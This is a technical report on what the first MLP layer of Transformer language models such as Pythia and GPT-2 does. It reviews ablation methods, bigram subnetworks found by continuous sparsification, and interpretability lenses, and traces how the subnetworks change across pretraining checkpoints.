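# The first MLP layers of Transformer language models and their role across pretraining

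## The first MLP layer and how its role is measured

A Transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The network is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Many papers call the MLP a feed-forward network (FFN).

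The first MLP seems to matter more than the later ones, even though all the blocks have the same shape. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone, and found more of those weights in the first MLP than in any other layer. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers one at a time. Deleting the first layer ruined every model they tried, and they proposed that it acts as an extension of the token embedding. These results measure different things, namely where certain weights are and how much damage a deletion does. Understanding what each one shows requires some technical background.

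### From text to the residual stream

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces the phrase "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70M, one of the open models that the research group EleutherAI built for such studies. A tokenizer first splits the phrase into five tokens, all but the first of which include the preceding space, and looks up their numbers in a vocabulary of 50,304 items: 510, 637, 309, 3047, 11066. It gives common words their own tokens and splits rarer words into pieces, which need not match a linguist's stems and suffixes.

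Each number then selects a row of the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary item. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Each attention or MLP layer computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream, so the stream after any block is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

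Only attention moves information from one position to another. At each position, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the matches as weights in a sum of value vectors. In "We were sitting on the river bank", this lets the vector at "bank" take in information from "river".

The MLP is simpler. In the notation of *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026):

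MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The input x is the vector at a single position. The matrix W₁ expands it, σ applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the original width; b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Without σ, the layer would reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Llama and many other recent models use a gated version with three matrices, which *RadixMLP* (2026) writes as W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Both versions compute the output at each position from that position's vector alone.

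Blocks are numbered from zero in the rest of this report, so the first MLP is the MLP in block 0, and block 1 is the second block. Code counts this way too, but mathematical notation usually counts from one, and papers mix the two. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov's label for a feature in the fifth attention layer begins with a 4. Chang and Bergen call the embeddings "layer zero" when they compare activations, so their layer one is the output of the first block.

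### Sequential and parallel blocks

Model designers have two ways of wiring attention and the MLP together. GPT-2 and Llama run them in sequence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the GPT-2 block as

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

output = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. Pythia runs the two in parallel, a scheme that *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an earlier EleutherAI model, writes as

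output = h + Attn(LN₁(h)) + MLP(LN₂(h))

The motive was speed. Adding the two results together before the chips exchange data saves a round of communication, which had increased throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase. But the change also has a major side effect on the first MLP.

In Pythia, the residual stream at the input of block 0 holds only the token's embedding. The first MLP takes a normalised copy of that embedding as input, without the output of block 0's attention. Normalisation and the MLP both process each position separately with fixed weights, so the token " man" produces exactly the same MLP output in every sentence and at every position. One could therefore compute the output once for each vocabulary item and store the results in a table.

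*Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) proposes doing this to save computation. Besides the parallel wiring, it requires that position not enter through the embedding. Pythia meets this second condition because it uses rotary position encoding, which acts on queries and keys inside attention. GPT-2 meets neither condition, because it runs attention before the MLP and adds a position vector to the embedding before block 0. Llama uses rotary encoding but also runs attention before the MLP, so the input to its first MLP already contains information from earlier tokens.

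In a parallel block 0, such as Pythia's, the MLP's output depends only on the current token. Lad and colleagues write that the first layer is "*only* a function of the current token," which is too broad because it doesn't hold for the attention layer in the same block or for the first MLP of GPT-2 or Llama. Those MLPs may still act mostly as token-level transformations, which depend on the current token and not on its context, but this needs to be tested. Pythia's first MLP cannot join the pieces of a split word, because the pieces are at different positions.

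### The sizes in Pythia 1B

Pythia 1B has 16 blocks and a width of 2,048, and its configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists an MLP width of 8,192.

| Part of Pythia 1B | Calculation | Weights | Share of non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 16.8 million | 2.1% |
| One MLP | 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 33.6 million | 4.2% |
| All 16 MLPs | 16 × 33.6 million | 536.9 million | 67% |
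| Token embedding table | 50,304 × 2,048 | 103.0 million | not included |

The shares are out of the 805,736,448 non-embedding parameters that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) list for the model in *Pythia*. The first MLP holds 4.2% of these, so about one in 24 weights picked at random from all 16 blocks would be in it. A method that puts half of its chosen weights there selects twelve times as many from the first MLP as expected by chance.

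A stored table of the first MLP's outputs would need 2,048 numbers for each of the 50,304 vocabulary items, or 103 million in total. That is as many as the embedding table holds and about three times as many as the MLP's own weights, so the MLP is, in this sense, a compressed form of its table. Graef reports a similar result for the larger Pythia-6.9B. Storing the first MLP's results together with block 0's queries, keys and values would remove 184.5 million weights but add even more stored numbers, making the model 6% larger.

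### Pretraining and checkpoints

Pretraining starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the predictions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step.

Biderman and colleagues released 154 training checkpoints for every Pythia model, whereas most developers release only the last one. The suite spans eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large English text collection, and another on a copy without near-duplicates. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of roughly 300 billion tokens per run. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step.

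Step 0 is a useful control because the model has learned nothing yet, so any pattern that an analysis finds there must come from the architecture or from the analysis itself. Unfortunately, the dense early checkpoints have run out by around step 1,000, which is when the models begin to give non-random answers on benchmark tasks, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). That team also trained nine more runs, with different random seeds, for each of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Pythia 1B is not among the five, so these releases can't be used to check how much a finding about it depends on its random seed.

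### Scores for predictions

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 0.69, and a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary gives 10.8. Pretraining minimises the average surprisal, which papers usually call the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model's average surprisal is the same as for a uniform guess among 20 tokens. Adding 1 to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

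Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, by summing P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) over every vocabulary item w. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Lad and colleagues use it to compare a damaged model's predictions with the intact model's, which doesn't measure how well the damaged model predicts real text. Chang and Bergen mostly report the correlation between two models' surprisals across many tokens. This correlation would be perfect even if one model's surprisals were all higher than the other's by the same amount.

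### Removing and replacing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. The component's output must be replaced with some vector, and the choice of vector affects the result. For the first MLP of a parallel model, the options can be described as changes to its lookup table. Zero ablation fills every row with zeros. Mean ablation puts an average output in every row; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes such averages from 20,000 samples, separately for each position. Resample ablation gives each position the output from some other input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the loss lowest. All four methods leave the embedding in the residual stream, so later layers still receive the current token, but without the first MLP's processing of it.

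Zero ablation is the most common choice and the hardest to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. If the rows of the table share a large common part, zero ablation removes that as well, and every later layer gets inputs unlike anything in its training. The resulting damage comes from both the lost information and the unfamiliar inputs. Mean ablation keeps the common part, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of the lost information alone. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation anyway to keep their deletions comparable with a companion experiment in which they swapped neighbouring layers.

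A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the model. Chang and Bergen define sufficiency more carefully, as producing the behaviour when added to a minimal network whose behaviour is already understood. A component can be necessary but not sufficient if it does one indispensable step of a longer computation, and sufficient but not necessary if it is one of two redundant copies.

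The choice of ablation can change the result substantially. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests a method for picking out the components behind a given prediction. The method's necessity score was 81% with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resampling. In the sufficiency test, which keeps only the chosen components and replaces everything else, the prediction was preserved in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Sufficiency was low under all three, but zero ablation made it look several times higher than the other two did.

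Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a related prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "the men in the park", after which a model should favour "are", and the corrupted prompt has "man" in place of "men". A researcher saves a component's output from the clean run, pastes it into the corrupted run and checks whether the model favours "are" again. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this direction as a test of sufficiency, and the reverse, pasting corrupted values into the clean run, as a test of necessity. This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than Chang and Bergen's, because the rest of the model is still running and may produce most of the result. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the pasted value may be incompatible with its new context, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. In Pythia, patching the first MLP at "park"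 cannot have any effect, because the token is the same in both prompts and so the MLP's output is too.

### Three things "concentration" can mean

Claims that some function is concentrated in the first MLP can refer to where the parameters lie, as Chang and Bergen's result does. Their result has a clear baseline, the 4.2%, but it depends on the search that selected the parameters, and a different search might find a different set that works as well.

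Concentration can also refer to how much damage removing a layer does, as in Lad and colleagues' deletions. This measure has no equivalent of the 4.2%, because damage does not add up across layers. Later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing one, and each removal changes the input to every later layer. Block 0 has the most layers after it, which could alone account for some of the harm from deleting it.

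Information found in the stream after block 0 may already have been in the embedding. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov think it very likely that the embedding of "man" already marks the word as singular, since it is singular in most sentences. To establish that the first MLP forms a piece of information, an experiment has to show that the information was missing, or at least unusable, before that layer.

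If the first MLP only rewrote each token's vector into the format that later layers need, deleting it would ruin the model even though the MLP had formed no new information.

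## Bigram subnetworks in fully trained models

Deleting a layer from a working model can show that the other layers depend on it, but not what the layer can do on its own. Chang and Bergen instead searched for a small subset of a model's weights that could still predict the next token reasonably well from the current one when all the other weights were set to zero.

The target was bigram predictions, P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁), in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Anyone with enough text can estimate these by counting. If " river" occurs 1,000 times and " bank" comes next 50 of those times, the estimate for " bank" is 0.05, whether the sentence began "We were sitting on the" or "They want to dam the".

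Chang and Bergen chose bigram prediction because it is simple enough to understand completely but still has a defined output for every possible input. Most behaviours that researchers trace through language models don't apply to every input. Subject-verb agreement, for example, comes up only at verbs. Models also go through a phase early in pretraining when their predictions closely resemble bigrams. Finally, a network that produces only bigram predictions would supply the well-understood minimal network that Chang and Bergen's definition of sufficiency requires. A researcher could add the weights thought to produce some other behaviour to this network and see how its predictions change.

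A bigram prediction needs no attention, so Pythia's first MLP already has all the input required to compute it. But the embedding stays in the residual stream, so later MLPs could in principle compute the same prediction, and the architecture alone does not determine where a search will find this computation.

### Continuous sparsification

Chang and Bergen define a bigram subnetwork as a subset of a model's weights that reproduces the bigram distribution when all the others are set to zero. Pythia 1B has about 805 million candidate weights, far too many to test every subset. Gradient descent can't choose a subset directly either, because it works by small adjustments and each weight must be either kept or dropped.

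Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, found a way around this while working on smaller image classifiers. Their method gives each weight w a new number m and replaces w in the network with

σ(βm) · w, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1, so the search can begin with weights that are partly in the network. As β grows, the sigmoid gets steeper and pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, depending on the sign of m. Chang and Bergen describe this as lowering the temperature, 1/β.

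Chang and Bergen froze the weights at their pretrained values and trained only the mask, whereas Savarese and colleagues had trained both together. Their search could therefore drop weights but not change them. They started every m at 0, which puts every weight at half strength, and multiplied β by 1.001 at each step. Starting from β = 1, this gives a β of about 148 after 5,000 steps and 22,000 after 10,000. A weight with m = 0.01 would have a multiplier of 0.50 at the start, 0.81 after 5,000 steps and almost exactly 1 after 10,000. With m = −0.01, the multiplier would instead fall to 0.19 and then to almost exactly 0. Training stopped when the number of weights with multipliers between 0.1 and 0.9 fell below 1% of the number with multipliers above 0.9. This usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps, after which rounding the multipliers to 0 or 1 made little difference.

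The search minimises

cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's distribution) + λ × (average multiplier)

The cross-entropy is lowest when the masked model gives exactly the bigram probabilities. The second term penalises the size of the subnetwork, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 100, the penalty in Pythia 1B starts at 50, several times the cross-entropy of a uniform guess over the vocabulary (10.8), and ends at about 0.17. Each weight kept adds roughly 0.00000012 to the loss, so the search tends to drop any weight that lowers the cross-entropy by less than that. With λ = 0, the search keeps about half of the weights, because nothing in the loss favours keeping or dropping most weights. Chang and Bergen ran the search on English web text with eight values of λ from 0 to 1,000.

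The mask does not cover the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix or layer normalisation, so every subnetwork keeps the full model's trained embeddings. It probably also leaves out the biases (the learned constants that each layer adds), since its 805,306,368 entries for Pythia 1B exactly match the number of weights in the attention and MLP matrices. The embeddings are not enough by themselves. When every weight the mask covers is set to zero, the correlation between the model's surprisals and bigram surprisals is 0.628 in Pythia 1B and only 0.305 in Pythia 160M. But the embeddings contribute a great deal, and a search through randomly initialised blocks does almost as well as one through trained blocks if the embeddings are trained.

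### The size and accuracy of the subnetworks

The search worked in all the models Chang and Bergen tried, including four sizes of Pythia (70 million to 1 billion parameters) and three sizes of GPT-2 (up to GPT-2 large, which has 774 million). In each model, the best subnetwork's surprisals had a correlation of at least 0.96 with bigram surprisals. The intact models, which use context, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74.

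The correlation rises with the number of weights in the subnetwork and levels off at around 10 million, whatever the size of the model. That is 12% of the masked weights in Pythia 160M but only 1.2% in Pythia 1B. For closer study, Chang and Bergen picked much sparser subnetworks, using the highest λ that kept the correlation within 0.04 of the result without a penalty.

| Model | Intact model's correlation with bigrams | Best subnetwork's correlation | Weights in the sparser subnetwork | Share of masked weights | Sparser subnetwork's correlation |
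|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 7,238,986 | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 1,378,087 | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 904,866 | 1.07% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 727,556 | 0.10% | 0.946 |

The sparser subnetwork of GPT-2 large falls slightly short of the paper's general result of 0.95. The sparser subnetworks also differ in size by a factor of ten, and the largest belongs to Pythia 160M, one of the two smallest models in the table. The claim that size is independent of the model therefore fits the plateau better than these subnetworks, although some of the variation may come from having only eight values of λ to choose from.

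Given the prompt "This is a sentence that", the sparser subnetwork of Pythia 1B continued with "the most of the most popular in the first time". Each word plausibly follows the one before it, but the whole is meaningless, as expected of a bigram model. A constant error in the surprisals would not affect the correlation, but Chang and Bergen report similar patterns with cross-entropy.

The concentration of these weights in the first MLP matters only if the full model uses them. A search through 805 million weights might find a combination that happens to produce bigram predictions in isolation but does nothing important in the intact model.

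### Removing the subnetwork from the full model

To check this, Chang and Bergen reversed the mask, setting the subnetwork's weights to zero and keeping all the others. They then measured the loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens of web text. For comparison, they removed a random set of weights of the same size, distributed the same way across the parts of the model.

Removing the random set had almost no effect, and GPT-2 large still produced fluent sentences about the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union. Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss drastically, and the model responded to the same prompt with one line break after another. The random set had just as many weights in the first MLP, so the damage must depend on which weights were removed there, not only on how many.

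Random weights are a weak comparison because the search selects weights with large effects, and removing other influential weights unrelated to bigrams might do just as much damage. Chang and Bergen's second comparison helps address this. They ran the search again with the full model's own predictions as the target, to find the small set of weights that best preserves the model's behaviour. They call the results optimal subnetworks. Removing one did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the optimal subnetworks were larger. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork had 0.93% of the weights, more than five times as many as the bigram subnetwork.

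The sparsest optimal subnetworks also behaved more like bigram models than like the full models they had been trained to imitate. With few weights available, bigram prediction seems to be an efficient way to approximate a language model. The bigram and optimal subnetworks also share many weights. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights are also in the optimal subnetwork. Picking the same number of weights at random within each part of the model would give an overlap of about 2.5%, so the actual overlap is 15.3 times chance. It is 12.7 times chance in GPT-2 large, 7.3 times in GPT-2 small and 3.8 times in Pythia 160M. Some of the excess may come from using the same search method twice, since any bias in the method toward certain weights would affect both results.

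The overlap is far from complete. In GPT-2 small, only 14.3% of the bigram subnetwork is in the optimal one. Chang and Bergen don't claim that their subnetworks are unique, so any one subnetwork may not include every place the model stores bigram information.

They conclude that the subnetworks are necessary for reasonable next-token predictions, which is a broader claim than saying the subnetworks are necessary for bigram predictions. By their definition, removing a circuit should remove its target behaviour and ideally leave the model's other behaviour intact, but removing these subnetworks disrupted nearly all of the model's behaviour. This result is consistent with the model building its predictions on top of bigrams. It is also consistent with later layers needing each token's vector in a certain format that the same weights produce.

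### The rotation in the first block

The residual stream represents the current token at the start of the model and must represent a prediction of the next token by the end. Chang and Bergen also looked at how far each layer's activations have moved from the first representation to the second.

For each layer, they recorded the stream at 128,000 token positions and fit two matrices using ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the coefficients small. One matrix maps the stream after that layer back to the original token embeddings, and the other maps it forward to the stream after the last block, just before the unembedding.

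Chang and Bergen reduced each matrix to a single number, the median angle of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues describe how the matrix stretches and turns different directions in the space. Each is in general a complex number a + bi, whose magnitude is the amount of stretching and whose angle is the amount of turning. Chang and Bergen ignored the stretching, reasoning that a feature keeps its direction when its values are only scaled. If two layers represent everything along the same directions, the matrix is close to the identity and the median angle is close to 0 degrees. A large matrix of independent random numbers would have a median angle of about 90 degrees.

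In GPT-2 large, the embeddings are 70.5 degrees from the output. After the first of the model's 36 blocks, the residual stream is 56.2 degrees from the input and 46.3 degrees from the output, so this block reduces the angle to the output by about a third. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this shift. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first block takes the stream to 47.0 degrees from the input and reduces the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. The shift is much smaller in random subnetworks of the same size and layout. It is also weaker in Pythia 1B's subnetwork, though still well above that of the random one.

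These numbers are for the whole first block, including its attention layer, and Chang and Bergen did not measure the MLP's share separately. The concentration of the subnetwork's weights suggests that the MLP does much of the turning but does not prove it, particularly for GPT-2, where the first MLP works on a vector that attention has already changed. The median also gives equal weight to every direction, including any along which the activations barely vary.

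Layers can also be compared without fitting maps between them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer, which records how the dimensions vary together, and measured how similar these matrices are across layers. When Chang and Bergen did this for Pythia 1B, the embeddings resembled none of the later layers, while some later layers formed groups of similar layers. The bigram subnetwork showed many of the same patterns with 0.17% of the weights. In the random subnetwork, all the layers looked nearly identical because so few weights hardly changed the activations.

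### Reading predictions from early layers

If the first block moves the stream towards next-token space, the full model might contain something like a bigram prediction at that point, which later blocks revise. The simplest method for reading such intermediate predictions is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It skips the remaining blocks and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the stream.

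GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so before block 0 the lens mostly returns the current token. After the first block of the largest GPT-2, the distribution already looked more like the model's final output than like the input. Some of the top tokens were plausible next tokens, but others were nonsense, such as "Garland".

At first, nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model discards the input almost immediately. Readers pointed out that KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The jump after the first block was much smaller when measured from the input instead of the output. The current token also often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The representation can therefore move far towards next-token space and still keep a good deal of information about the current token, which later layers need for tasks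 such as copying a rare word.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information along the same directions as the final layer. Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails. The lens's top token was often the current token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, so the early switch in GPT-2 is not universal, at least as measured by this lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By comparison, the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

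The tuned lens, an alternative to the logit lens, applies an affine map, Ah + b, to the residual stream h before applying the logit lens. A and b are trained separately for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens.

Chang and Bergen think the tuned lens has the opposite fault. It can rotate and rescale the stream so freely that it may produce predictions the model never makes at that layer. To test this, they applied a linear map to the raw embeddings. The resulting surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.936 in Pythia 1B and 0.921 in a retrained copy of GPT-2 small. A lens of this kind can therefore produce good bigram predictions before the first block, when the model itself has not yet predicted the next token.

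In Pythia 1B, the embeddings already contain most of the information behind a bigram prediction, and a single linear map can extract it. The first MLP may therefore rearrange this information more than it adds to it. In Pythia 160M, the linear map reached only 0.615, compared with 0.964 for the best subnetwork, so the smaller model depends much more on its blocks.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B and three other models. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early choices had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe them as statistical guesses the model makes for lack of context.

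Bigram predictions would look similar, because a comma or a word like " the" is the most likely token to follow many others. But so would the predictions of a lens that can extract very little, since a map trained to match the final predictions will then drift towards the average prediction, which common tokens also dominate. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens so that the most frequent token contributed to training only a thousandth as often, and it was still the top prediction overwhelmingly often. This makes a simple bias towards frequent tokens an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't answer Chang and Bergen's objection, which is about predictions that the lens itself constructs.

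The Jacobian lens, a newer method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids fitting a map to the final predictions. It measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the stream after the last block, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the motive was to avoid a problem with the tuned lens, which learns correlations and tends to skip ahead to the final answer on problems with unspoken intermediate steps. But the Jacobian lens gives noisy and largely uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of the model, so it doesn't settle the question about the first block.

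Chang and Bergen therefore say only that the rotation would fit the idea that full models make hidden bigram predictions. They concede that continuous sparsification might be too strong a probe, but argue against this using the ablations and the overlap with optimal subnetworks.

### Token-detecting neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found bigram-like behaviour by examining single MLP neurons rather than searching for a subnetwork. These neurons are the entries of the wide vector between the layer's two matrices. They studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero, so each neuron is either on or off, and when on it adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the residual stream.

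Token detectors are neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Here, a neuron counts as a token detector if it is active at least 95% of the time when one of a set of up to five tokens is present, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. OPT 66B has 5,351 such neurons, most of which respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

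The "weather" neuron adds a vector that, when projected onto the vocabulary, raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions", which are natural next words, and lowers the scores of " weather" and its variants. Over 80% of the detectors in the 66B model lower the scores of their own triggers in this way. A neuron that does both moves the residual stream away from the current token and towards the next one. Chang and Bergen's rotation measures this movement in aggregate. The projection relies on the same assumption as the logit lens, so it is less reliable for the earliest layers.

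The detectors are much more spread out than the bigram subnetworks. Chang and Bergen describe them as occurring across all layers and note that the change happens much earlier in their own results. Voita and colleagues actually counted detectors only in the first half of each network, but within that half the layers divide up the vocabulary. In OPT 66B, each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly ones that earlier layers don't cover, and together the layers cover over 10,000. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. In smaller models, which are closer in size to those Chang and Bergen studied, the number rises over the early layers and then falls.

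Both findings can be true. The sparsity penalty favours small sets of weights that predict bigrams well, so it would tend to drop later detectors that add only a little. A first MLP that encodes each token in a combination of many neurons would have few detectors by Voita and colleagues' strict definition, even if it contributed a lot to bigram prediction. Voita and colleagues also did not remove the detectors to test whether the model's predictions got worse. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites the neurons and the subnetworks together as evidence that Transformers compute the probabilities of short token sequences. The two studies differ on where this happens, but some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models, since the neuron study used OPT and the subnetwork study used GPT-2 and Pythia.

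## Bigram subnetworks from the first to the last pretraining checkpoint

All the subnetworks described so far come from fully trained models. Chang and Bergen also ran their search at 16 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of a retrained GPT-2 small. At every checkpoint, the first MLP held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. This was true even at step 0, before any training, so training can't be the only reason for the pattern.

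### The early n-gram phase

Full models briefly behave like bigram models early in pretraining. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so a bigram model uses only the previous token. A unigram model uses no context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the predictions of four models with unigram and bigram distributions throughout pretraining. Two were Transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two were LSTMs, an older type of network. The predictions of all four first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while still getting closer to the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. Token frequency influenced the early predictions so strongly that the surprisal of some rare words, such as "lollipop", rose towards values higher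 than a uniform guess would give. The Transformers started with random position vectors, so nothing in their architecture favoured the neighbouring token. The progression from unigram to bigram predictions may therefore come from the prediction task itself.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times for *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. The retrained GPT-2 in the checkpoint study comes from this work. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions included the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions were coherent sentences. The models' surprisals were closest to unigram surprisals near step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams, in that order. Each step in these runs covers a sixty-fourth as much text as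 a step in Pythia's, so their step numbers can't be compared directly.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* extends this to more than 1,400 checkpoints. The same order appeared in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in Mamba and RWKV, which are not Transformers. The larger models later moved further away from unigrams and bigrams than the smaller ones did. Since models without Transformer blocks go through the same phase, the phase alone is not evidence that the first MLP has a special role.

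The timing of Pythia's bigram phase depends on how it is measured. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) measured Pythia's loss on artificial text generated from the unigram and bigram frequencies of its training data. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again, probably because the models had begun to learn in context, picking up the statistics of the sequence in front of them. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that on ordinary text, Pythia's predictions correlate most strongly with bigram and trigram probabilities at around step 1,000. These dates need not conflict, because a model that has started to use longer contexts will do worse on text whose longer contexts are meaningless, but its surprisals on ordinary text can still resemble a bigram model's.

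Two other studies find the same progression without comparing models to n-grams of a fixed length. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that gives 90% of the model's full-context performance on it. Models learned tokens with shorter dependency lengths first, and this trend continued steadily past 256 tokens. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia with a model that looks up the longest stretch of preceding text that also appears in the training data. Agreement between the two rose while Pythia's final-layer vectors spread over more dimensions. It peaked late in that period, then levelled off or fell slightly.

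Models trained with different seeds are also most alike around this time. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often small Pythia models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000.

### The later peak of the subnetwork

At each checkpoint, Chang and Bergen ran the search with five strengths of the sparsity penalty. They then fitted a power law relating the number of weights in a subnetwork to its correlation with bigram surprisals, and used it to estimate the correlation at 500,000, 1 million and 10 million weights. This allows checkpoints to be compared at the same subnetwork size, although each curve is fitted to the results of only five searches.

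In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks kept getting closer to bigram predictions after the full model had begun to move away from them. The subnetworks fit best near step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's peak. By step 4,000, the model had seen about 8.4 billion tokens, or 3% of its training data. In Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small, the subnetworks peaked more than 1,000 steps after the full model started to diverge from bigram predictions.

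Chang and Bergen conclude that models keep learning bigrams after this stops being visible in their predictions. This is plausible, because as a model adds information from context to a bigram prediction, its output will look less like a bigram model's, however good the underlying bigram prediction is. They suggest that the subnetwork's peak might mark the point when the model has fully learned bigrams.

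After the peak, a subnetwork needs more weights to match bigram predictions equally well. With 500,000 weights, its estimated correlation with bigram surprisals in Pythia 1B falls from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. The share of the variance in bigram surprisals that the subnetwork fails to capture (one minus the squared correlation) grows from 10% to 16%. The model still contains the bigram information at the last checkpoint, since a search without any penalty reaches a correlation of 0.987. The subnetwork may need more weights because later training partly reuses the same weights for finer predictions, which makes the bigram part harder to isolate.

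Trained models also show signs of the early phase. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports that models still give common words more probability than their 5-gram statistics would justify. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that the bigram phase can cause lasting errors. One of its examples compares "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to", where corpus counts favour "about" by 649 to 1. If such statistics push a model strongly in the wrong direction early on, it may never fully recover. This hypothesis is about OPT and doesn't identify the weights responsible.

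### The location of the weights

Chang and Bergen examined where the subnetwork's weights are in Pythia 1B, using the searches with λ = 100. The first MLP held the plurality of the weights at every checkpoint, and the results were similar for the other two models.

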